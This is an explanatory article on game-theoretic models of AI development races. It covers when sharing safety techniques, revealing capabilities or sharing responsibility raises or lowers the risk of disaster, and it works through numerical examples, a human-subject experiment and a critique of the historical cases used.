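# Does sharing safety advances between rivals in an AI race lower the risk of disaster? The GovAI game-theoretic models

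## The question and how the models represent a race

A technology race is a contest in which rivals, usually states or companies, try to be the first to deploy a powerful new technology. If the technology is dangerous, each rival has reasons both to hurry and to be careful, and one rival's carelessness can hurt them all. Between 2021 and 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager, who now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, built a family of game-theoretic models of such races. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Trager worked with several co-authors, some of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their main example is advanced AI. They wanted to know what affects the chance of a shared disaster, and whether rivals can lower it by sharing what they have, such as safety advances.

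An imagined future shows why sharing safety advances may not lower the risk of disaster. Paolo Bova and other members of Modeling Cooperation, a team of independent researchers who build models of AI competition, described it in August 2022 when they announced a web app made with Trager. It also appears on the page for GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Safety researchers find a way to align many AI systems, that is, to make them act according to human values, with a fairly small loss of performance. They tell every relevant company and government. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

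Sharing safety advances may not lower the risk of disaster, because a developer that can make a given system safer can instead field a more powerful system at the old level of risk. In a race, the more powerful system is more likely to win. If both rivals respond this way (called risk compensation), their systems become more powerful and the risk stays the same.

None of the authors thinks this always happens. They use the models to find out when it does, which depends largely on what the rivals share.

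### The papers

The web app is the public version of the safety-performance tradeoff model by Trager, Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, who described it in an August 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation still maintains the app, according to the team's page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects.

Two more working papers date from the same year. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. The November 2022 version is marked "preliminary", and Trager's publication list at CERIS, a school of diplomacy in Brussels, gives no journal for it. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the competitor with more technical knowledge or capability (the leader) can persuade the one with less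 (the laggard) to stay out of the race. The July 2022 draft is also marked preliminary.

The fourth paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), studies how a race is affected by how much rivals know about each other's capabilities. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), describes the players as "firms or states" racing to build transformative AI, while the journal version describes two states racing for a military technology. The payoffs are the same in both, and the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the players are governments or companies.

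A related paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), finds that when competitors are identical, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely only if performance scales faster than safety.

These models descend from the 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Economists still start from it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

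### What the models have in common

The basic race has two competitors, which is a common simplification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends it as a reasonable fit for the race between the United States and China, while granting that companies and smaller states may also be players. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which examines whether AI developers can agree to slow down, also models two firms. Stafford and colleagues extended their own model to three or more players and found that their main results still held.

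For each competitor, a race can end in a win, a win for the rival, or a disaster, meaning an accident or loss of control that one competitor causes and that harms both. Emery-Xu and colleagues give these outcomes the values 1, 1 − η and 0, while Stafford and colleagues give them 0, −e and −1. Adding 1 to each of Stafford and colleagues' values puts them on the same scale as the first set, so η and e are the same quantity. Both papers call this quantity enmity, which is how much a competitor loses when its rival wins without a disaster.

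Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity can be high. The competitors may be old rivals, or the technology may give the winner such a large advantage that losing the race is dangerous in itself. A race to build the next fighter jet has low enmity even between bitter rivals, because the loser ends up only slightly worse off than the winner.

The race to build the atomic bomb involved both a risk of disaster and fear of a rival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some of his colleagues kept worrying until the first test, in 1945. The United States continued partly because it feared a German bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that it would have accepted less risk if Britain had been building the bomb instead of Germany.

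Stafford and colleagues keep enmity below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. Their model therefore does not cover a government that would rather see the world destroyed than see its rival win. Within the model, more enmity either raises the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern, and they allow the case in which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

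The competitors also face a safety-performance tradeoff. They choose between a more capable version of the technology, which is more likely to win, and a safer one. The tradeoff can apply to how they use a technology as well as how they build it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain but also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

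In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state starts with a capability x and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so more safety means lower performance. If the state wins, s is the probability that it deploys the technology without a disaster. A state with capability 1.2 that picks s = 0.9 has a performance of 0.3 and a 10% risk of disaster if it wins. If it picks s = 0.5 instead, its performance rises to 0.7 and the risk to 50%.

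In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states also choose when to deploy. Each turn, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it can build (full implementation). Once it knows enough, it can instead deploy a less capable version that it understands better (partial implementation). Waiting gives it time to learn, but the rival may deploy first.

### Equilibrium, with numbers

The models predict what competitors will do by finding an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no competitor can gain by changing only its own strategy. A small example shows how this works and why an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

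Suppose that developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast. A careful developer never causes a disaster, but a fast one that wins causes one 30% of the time. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning; otherwise the fast one wins 80% of the time. Enmity is 0.9, so a rival's safe win is worth 0.1.

If A is fast and B is careful, A wins and avoids disaster with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which adds the same amount to A's expected payoff. B wins the other 20% of the time, always safely, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.58. The other cells in the table are calculated the same way, with A's payoff listed first.

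| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 0.550, 0.550 | 0.256, 0.580 |
| A fast | 0.580, 0.256 | 0.385, 0.385 |

A expects a higher payoff from being fast than from being careful, whether B is careful (0.580 against 0.550) or fast (0.385 against 0.256). B's position is identical, so the only equilibrium is for both to be fast. Each then expects 0.385, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If both were careful, each would expect 0.550 and there would be no chance of disaster. Neither can reach that outcome alone, because slowing down alone mainly makes the other more likely to win.

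If enmity falls to 0.2, a rival's safe win is worth 0.8. Two careful developers then expect 0.90 each, and one that switches to fast expects only 0.72. Even against a fast rival, a developer does slightly better by being careful (0.648 against 0.630). Both therefore choose to be careful, which removes the danger even though the technology is as hazardous as before.

The better choice also depends on the odds of winning. If enmity is again 0.9 but the fast developer beats a careful one only 60% of the time, being fast against a careful rival yields 0.46, less than the 0.55 from staying careful. Being careful also yields more than being fast when the rival is fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning a race.

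The published models allow more than two choices, and some have several equilibria for the same parameter values. When there are several, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest chance of disaster. Real rivals might fail to coordinate on that equilibrium, so the reported figures describe a best case.

### Four things that "sharing" can mean

The papers' results on sharing differ partly because "sharing" means different things in them. Each kind of sharing changes a different part of the example above.

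1. Rivals can receive safety techniques. In the example, this lowers the 30%. Stafford and colleagues study it by comparing races in which the most capable version of the technology is more or less likely to cause a disaster. The figure is the same for both players, so in effect the technique has already reached everyone. What they want to know is whether the players then stick to their old choices.

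2. Rivals can reveal how capable they are. The technology stays as it was, and only the competitors' beliefs about their chances change. Albert Einstein, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They compare three situations: nobody knows even their own capability, each state knows only its own, or each knows both.

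3. Rivals can share responsibility for safety, in the sense that the loser's carelessness also causes harm. A laggard might run dangerous tests of its own, or deploy a flawed system before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues write γ for the winner's share of the responsibility and let it vary from 1, where only the winner's choice matters, down to 0.5, where both count equally. At 0.5, one careful developer and one fast one in the example would face a 15% chance of disaster whoever won. Nothing passes between the rivals here.

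4. A leader can give technology in return for restraint. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of work, and the leader shares other discoveries with it, a bargain that Stafford and Trager model on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. What changes hands need not be safety knowledge, and their model has no investment in safety.

*The IAEA Solution* is the only paper in which a player can choose to share. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares a race with safer technology to a race with riskier technology, and the journal article compares races with more and less information. Both can show whether the world is safer after sharing has happened, but neither explains why a competitor would choose to help or inform its rival.

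In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call γ the "safety-sharing parameter", a name that could mislead a quick reader. They report that disaster becomes more likely as the winner's share of responsibility falls. This finding concerns shared responsibility and has no bearing on whether giving safety techniques to a rival is dangerous. The same summary recommends "sharing safety knowledge with the leader" as one way to encourage capable competitors to take more care.

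## When giving rivals safety techniques lowers or raises risk

Stafford and colleagues work out when risk compensation outweighs the benefit of a safety technique that both rivals receive. They conclude that a modest safety advance can raise the chance of disaster if the rivals had been holding back the most capable versions of their AI.

### The rules of the race

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level. Each state sees both levels, then either waits or implements a version of the technology whose capability is no higher than its own knowledge. A state at level 2 can implement fully (capability 2) or partially (capability 1), while a state at level 1 can only implement fully.

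A full implementation causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a partial one with a lower probability, δ₁. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ₁ at capability 1 and a lower probability σ₂ at capability 2. If neither happens, the state wins. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. When the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which state goes first. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, the race continues.

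A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk, which is why a state might wait. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1.

### Two opposing effects

Suppose a new technique lowers δ₀, the risk of full implementation. If the states don't change their choices, the chance of disaster falls or stays the same. But the lower risk makes full implementation more tempting, and a state that holds back while its rival doesn't will usually lose, because the more capable version goes first.

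Stafford and colleagues chart both effects for a race in which the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. With enmity at 0.3, behaviour changes when δ₀ is about 20% and again when it is about 17%. The last column below follows from the model's rules and the chart's parameters (δ₁ = 0.05, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05, α = 0.25).

| Risk of full implementation (δ₀) | What the states do in the safest equilibrium | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
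|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both implement partially | 4% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader implements partially and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both implement fully | 9% to 10% |
| Just below 17% | Both implement fully at every stage | 18% |

Once δ₀ is below 17%, the rivals are already racing without restraint, so further safety advances reduce the chance of disaster, but never to its starting level. Even at δ₀ = 5%, the lowest value these parameters allow, the chance of disaster is about 5%.

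### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow when both states are at level 2. Suppose both deploy the same version, with disaster probability δ and harmless-failure probability σ. The first attempt causes a disaster with probability δ. The second happens only if the first fails harmlessly, so it adds σδ. Another risky period follows only if both attempts fail harmlessly (σ²) and neither state reaches level 3, which has probability (1 − α)². Adding up all the periods gives the overall risk:

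δ(1 + σ) / (1 − σ²(1 − α)²)

With the same parameters as before, partial implementation by both states gives 0.05 × 1.5 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.5625), or 8.7%. Full implementation gives about 1.05 × δ₀.

Partial implementation is an equilibrium only if neither state gains by switching to full implementation alone. At e = 0.3, each state expects a payoff of −0.224 when both implement partially, and switching alone becomes better when δ₀ falls below about 21%. If δ₀ is 22%, a state that switches alone expects −0.234, so neither switches. If a shared technique cuts δ₀ to 20%, switching alone yields −0.214, and partial implementation is no longer an equilibrium. Once both have switched, each expects −0.329, so the technique has left both worse off.

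| | Lowest equilibrium risk at δ₀ = 22% | Lowest equilibrium risk at δ₀ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.3 | 8.7% (both partial) | 21.0% (both full) |
| Enmity 0.6 | 23.1% (both full) | 21.0% (both full) |

At e = 0.3, the technique would have to bring δ₀ below about 8.3% to make the race safer than it was at the start. That means removing more than three fifths of the original risk.

At e = 0.6, the states already implement fully at 22%, so the same technique lowers the risk. This is why Stafford and colleagues say that safety advances are more likely to help between bitter rivals. Advances can still raise the risk between such rivals, but only for riskier technologies, and the increase is then larger. The break-even point at e = 0.6 is about 34%, and cutting δ₀ from 35% to 33% raises the overall risk from 8.7% to 35%.

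### How robust is the result?

Stafford and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for tied states when δ₁ is low enough and σ₁ is in a middle range. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical computation over a wide range of parameters.

The biggest caveat is that rivals may not end up in the safest equilibrium. In the worked example at e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 22%, full implementation by both states is also an equilibrium, and rivals in that equilibrium would gain from the technique because their risk would fall from 23.1% to 21.0%. At this level of enmity, full implementation is an equilibrium for every value of δ₀ that the paper's assumptions allow. So the technique does harm only if the rivals trust each other to hold back.

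The sudden jump in risk also comes partly from the small number of options. A state at level 2 can deploy only two versions, so a slight change in δ₀ can make it switch from a 5% risk of disaster per attempt to a 20% risk.

Besides the version with more players, two extensions leave the main result standing:

- In the first, a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. States then have no reason to deploy early just to stop a rival from causing a disaster, but they still want to win. Stafford and colleagues mention the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people.
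- In the second, level 3 is no longer perfectly safe, so waiting is worth less. The overall risk still rises and then falls as δ₀ increases.

### Are the gains eroded or reversed?

The safety-performance tradeoff model leads to a milder conclusion. In its announcement of the web app, Modeling Cooperation describes a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, and competition can push companies to use the whole gain to increase performance.

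Modeling Cooperation compare this with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where they say people's extra risk-taking usually offsets part of the benefit. Unlike drivers, however, AI companies are competing for a prize. The team say a breakthrough could even raise the total risk, but they call this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". That outcome would require the breakthrough to work at every level of performance and the winner to be decided by one particular formula.

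Modeling Cooperation also describe a case in which safety advances always reduce risk. Beyond some level of performance, further gains may be prohibitively costly, however much risk a company accepts. Companies at this boundary can't turn extra safety into extra performance. Careless companies are the most likely to be there already, so small advances help most when companies are careless. Fairly cautious companies operate well below the boundary, where only a very large advance is sure to reduce risk. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety advance might itself push the boundary outwards. In that case, they expect some risk compensation, though less than among companies far from the boundary.

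Jensen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the safety-performance tradeoff model, published equations for a close relative. Each player buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

"Safety" here means the odds that the player does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of not causing one. The α in this model is unrelated to the α above. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A safety technique that everyone receives corresponds to an increase in A.

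In one example, two identical players have α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, lose only the prize in a disaster, and each start with a 90% chance of not causing one. In equilibrium, a small increase in A raises the odds of safety about 64% as much as it would if spending stayed the same. The players spend less on safety and more on performance, which cancels roughly a third of the gain, but the risk of disaster still falls.

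Other assumptions do produce a reversal. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop. Each sees immediately when the other stops. The risk of disaster comes from developing the technology and rises as the technology advances. In the simplest version, the firms stop when the danger of continuing equals the proportional gain in profit from doing so.

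Suppose that each unit of progress raises profits at a rate of 20%, and that the hazard is 0.1 times the level of technology. The firms stop at level 2, by which point the total chance of disaster is 18%. If a safety technique halves the hazard at every level, they go on to level 4, and the total chance rises to 33%. If a performance boundary kept them at level 2, the same technique would instead lower the total chance to about 10%.

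Modeling Cooperation's judgment of "highly unlikely" therefore looks too confident. The reversal in this example can happen without a special formula for picking a winner, but it depends on each advance being worth about as much, in proportion, as the last. If the gains shrink quickly enough as the technology improves, the technique lowers the total risk.

The kind of safety progress matters too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms face a hazard only when the most advanced system is ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 per unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's. With a constant hazard of 1.2, the firms can limit themselves to the pace of safety research in equilibrium, and racing at every stage is not an equilibrium. If a one-off advance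 cuts the hazard to 0.4, they can no longer sustain that restraint. But if safety research speeds up to 90% of their top speed, they can sustain it again, even at a hazard of 0.4, because firms that wait for safety research then move almost as fast as firms that race, so racing gains little.

### An experiment with people

There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a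 setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum setback risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. If this difference is real, it is mild risk compensation. A winner's average setback risk was about 6% in the 10% group and 33% in the 60% group. If the 10% group had chosen Unsafe only as often as the 60% group, its risk would have been 5.6%, so the extra risk-taking added less than one percentage point.

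The difference may not be real. The planned comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no effect. The researchers added the 10% group later, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is not statistically significant. The setbacks were private, so the experiment is closest to Stafford and colleagues' first extension. The prize was only £2. The experiment gives a little support to erosion over reversal, but it doesn't show how a real AI developer would respond.

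### When to release a safety technique

Stafford and colleagues conclude from their model that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the work can substantially reduce the risk of powerful technologies. In other cases, they suggest, researchers might do more good by working on a less potent version of a technology, so that states use it instead of the more capable one.

The paper's example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use while substantial risks remain. The paper adds that sharing safety research is not always harmful.

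The advice to wait depends on whether the rivals are currently holding back. In the worked example, releasing the technique adds 12.3 percentage points of risk if they are holding back and removes 2.1 points if they are already implementing fully. On these numbers, release lowers the expected risk only if the chance that they are holding back is below about 15%. This is the worst case for release, because the technique takes δ₀ across the break-even point. By contrast, a cut from 30% to 28% at e = 0.3 would change nothing.

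Making the less potent version safer looks like the better option. In the earlier example with δ₀ at 20% and e = 0.3, restraint has broken down and the risk is 21%. If researchers lower the risk of partial implementation from 5% to 3%, restraint becomes an equilibrium again, and the lowest overall risk falls to about 5%. The rivals still have to coordinate on that equilibrium, but the technique gives them no new reason to deploy anything more dangerous.

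### Close races and capable laggards

Transferring knowledge can also change the gap between rivals. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than a race with a laggard, because a laggard can reach a given level of performance only by taking more risk. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system that it understands better.

This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. The authors measure the second condition by 1 − σ₁, the probability that an attempt at capability 1 ends the race, by a win or a disaster. They multiply it by enmity and, under certain conditions on the other parameters, get three cases:

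- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no risk. A tied state that waits has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. A partial attempt avoids this cost with probability 1 − σ₁ but adds a disaster risk of δ₁, so it isn't worth making.
- If e(1 − σ₁) is higher but below a further threshold, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a close race is riskier than one with a gap.
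- Above that threshold, the laggard gambles, and the race with a gap is riskier.

Help that closes the gap can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, with e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 22%, the chance of disaster is about 4% when one state is behind and 8.7% when they are tied. The result reverses with the parameters used to illustrate capable laggards (δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75, α = 0.01). If enmity is 0.9 and σ₁ is 0.86, the lowest equilibrium risk is about 41% with a gap and 7% in a tie.

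The danger comes from laggards that are moderately far behind. One that is very far behind gives up, so helping it a little may turn a harmless competitor into a reckless one. Stafford and colleagues make the same point about a world in which states can easily steal each other's secrets. In their three-player version, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader when enmity and laggard capability are at intermediate values.

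The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers weak support for the idea that players who are behind take more risks. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. A rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was a stronger predictor of choosing Unsafe than a player's position in the race.

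*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues for closing the gap completely. If every AI lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard that its own research added. In the paper's model, labs would then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. In its illustrative scenario, a common rule stretches the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so publication would leave gaps of the kind that worry Stafford and colleagues.

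Stafford and colleagues are wary of using their result to decide which side to help. They suggest outsiders may do better to reduce enmity by building institutions that help rivals trust each other, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

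## Revealing capabilities and sharing responsibility for safety

In the races that Stafford and colleagues model, each state can see how much its rival knows, but real rivals often can't. How close the rivals are and how much luck the race involves determine whether this visibility would make the world safer.

### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first AI. As in the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team's performance is its capability minus its safety. Capability lies between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team with the highest performance always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by reducing safety when μ is small.

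They compare the same three cases as Emery-Xu and colleagues: no information, private information (each team knows only its own capability) and public information (each knows everyone's). For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| μ = 2.5, enmity 0.9 | 0% | 19% | 32% |

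The risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. In the last row, letting teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk by two thirds, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". With private information, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. With public information, teams cut corners whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close.

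### Adding luck

In their 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues call two of these assumptions extreme, that even a tiny lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can do harm. The journal version by Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxes both.

To add luck, they make a state's chance of winning

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

Here k is the state's own performance (capability x minus safety s), k′ is its rival's performance, e is the base of natural logarithms, η is enmity, and m is decisiveness. At m = 0, each side has an equal chance of winning the race. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race.

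Suppose two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety by 0.1, which adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at m = 1, to 65% at m = 6 and to 88% at m = 20.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same curve, with a parameter for technological uncertainty equal to 1/m. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate luck with the example of Soviet scientists, who discovered before Enrico Fermi that graphite could slow neutrons but failed to apply the discovery in their nuclear programme.

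### What rivals do when they can see each other

With public information and extreme decisiveness, the leader's safety is min(1, Δ/η), where Δ is the gap in capability. At η = 0.9, gaps of 0.09, 0.45 and 0.9 give safety of 10%, 50% and 100%.

The threat of being overtaken determines these levels. With a gap of 0.45, if the leader chose 60% safety, the laggard could overtake it by choosing just under 15%. Winning would then be worth almost 0.15 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 50%, where overtaking no longer benefits the laggard. To win, the laggard would have to go below 5% safety, making victory worth less than the 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 it gets from losing.

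Luck changes this. Solving the model's equilibrium conditions at η = 0.9 gives these chances of disaster:

| Capability gap | m = 3 | m = 6 | Extreme decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 26% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 18% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 0% |

Close races become much safer as m falls, because cutting corners on safety gives a competitor less of an advantage. Races with a wide gap between competitors are riskier at moderate m than at the extreme, because a trailing competitor that neglects safety sometimes wins.

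### Is public information safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the crossover comes at m = 6.

Two opposing effects produce this result. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and compete harder. For example, at extreme decisiveness, a state that knows only its own capability chooses safety of x/(1 + η), which is 74% for a state with capability 1.4. If that state learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it raises its safety to 100%, but if it learns that its rival's is 1.35, it cuts its safety to under 6%.

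As m falls, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities soon become more careful, because sacrificing a little safety no longer wins the race. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. Those with low capability still expect to be behind and still gamble, and luck gives them more chances to win. Below some level of m, public information is therefore safer than private information.

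Risk is never higher when states know nothing about capabilities than when they have private information, meaning each knows only its own. A state that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being the laggard, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would help it overtake a rival or endanger a lead it already has. With the same μ and η, such states take no risk until m reaches about 4.8, and their risk at m = 6 is only about 5%. Policymakers can hardly use this result, though, because a developer can't easily forget what it knows about its own capability.

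The crossover at m = 6 applies to one pair of values for μ and η. The same pair appears in the middle row of the first table, where private and public information are equally risky under extreme decisiveness. The extra danger from public information must therefore fade again as m becomes very large. Under the journal article's condition, public information is riskier at that extreme if μ is above 2.84 when η = 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the threshold at about 1.44, so the printed condition is probably a mistake.

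### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the second assumption by making the chance of avoiding disaster a weighted average of both states' safety, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

When neither state knows its capability, sharing responsibility multiplies the safety that each chooses by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). The first term is the share of a state's own safety that protects it when it wins. The second is the share that protects it when its rival wins, weighted by 1 − η, the value it places on a rival's victory. At η = 0.9, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.55, a cut of 45%. With μ = 1.44 and m = 10, safety falls from 89% to 49%, and the chance of disaster rises from 11% to 51%. The cut is smaller if safety was already capped at 1. At m = 4, for example, safety falls from 100% to 58%.

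This is a public-good effect. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so it is less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. They note that states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, and attribute the difference to each state keeping more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

Risk also depends on which states tend to win (a selection effect). With private information and enmity below 1, weak states become more careful because their choices now matter even if they lose. Moderately strong states become the riskiest, and they win more often. With public information, the loser is usually the weaker and less careful state, and its carelessness now adds to the risk. In simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, the risk under public information rises steadily as γ falls.

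Shared responsibility also weakens the case for revealing a large gap. At extreme decisiveness, a laggard that knows it is far behind still chooses safety of at most 1 − η, or 10% at η = 0.9, so the race is safe only because the laggard loses. If γ were 0.5 and neither state changed its behaviour, a leader with 100% safety and a laggard with 10% would face a 45% chance of disaster.

In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader, but this goes beyond what the model shows. In the model, each unit of safety always reduces performance by one unit, and no parameter represents a technique that achieves the same safety with a smaller loss of performance.

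Adding such a parameter gives the suggestion some support. Suppose two states are tied, capabilities are public, γ = 1, m = 6 and η = 0.9. Each chooses 37% safety, so the chance of disaster is 63%. If a technique halves the performance both must give up for a given level of safety, each doubles its safety to 74% and gives up as much performance as before. There is no risk compensation, and the risk falls to 26%. If only one state gets the technique, the risk falls to 42%. But these figures assume that each increase in safety takes away the same amount of performance, and the models in the previous section show that a different tradeoff can easily erode or reverse the gain.

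### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, sorted by how much risk the laggard took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public information | High risk: the Space Race | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The cases fit less well than the table suggests. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from that year, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, also reports only a few Soviet launch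 complexes in operation or under construction. Yet by 1965 the United States had over 1,000 missiles. If a mistaken belief that it was behind had driven the build-up, learning the truth should have slowed it. Most of the build-up also consisted of stockpiling an existing weapon, which the article elsewhere treats as a different kind of race.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the United States hurry in the Space Race. Its launch attempt that December failed, and it put up its first satellite in January 1958. But Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the Space Race was probably less risky than many other races. The accident they cite, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, came decades later and was not a disaster for both rivals.

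South Africa is the weakest case. The article credits secrecy with preventing a race and dates the country's first weapon to 1979, but the Soviet Union had found its test site two years earlier. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the site and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop the programme. South Africa cancelled its planned test under international pressure, according to the Nuclear Museum. The article also calls the 1979 weapon thermonuclear, but Enger (2008), in *South Africa’s nuclear weapons programme*, describes an arsenal of six simple gun-type bombs. It is hard to see why a country with such an arsenal belongs in the column for a small gap with a capable leader.

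The model leaves out the incentives created by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members receive civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build weapons. Argentina and Brazil may have chosen not to build weapons for those reasons, whatever they knew about the capability gap. The article attributes North Korea's decision to build them to its high enmity, but it does not measure enmity separately.

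The table can't test the model because it has only one case per cell, and each was chosen to fit. A test would need to vary what rivals can see. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, every player could see the opponent's progress and past choices, so there was no hidden-information condition for comparison.

### When to disclose capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively advise openness about capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They find secrecy safer in the final stages or in a well-established field.

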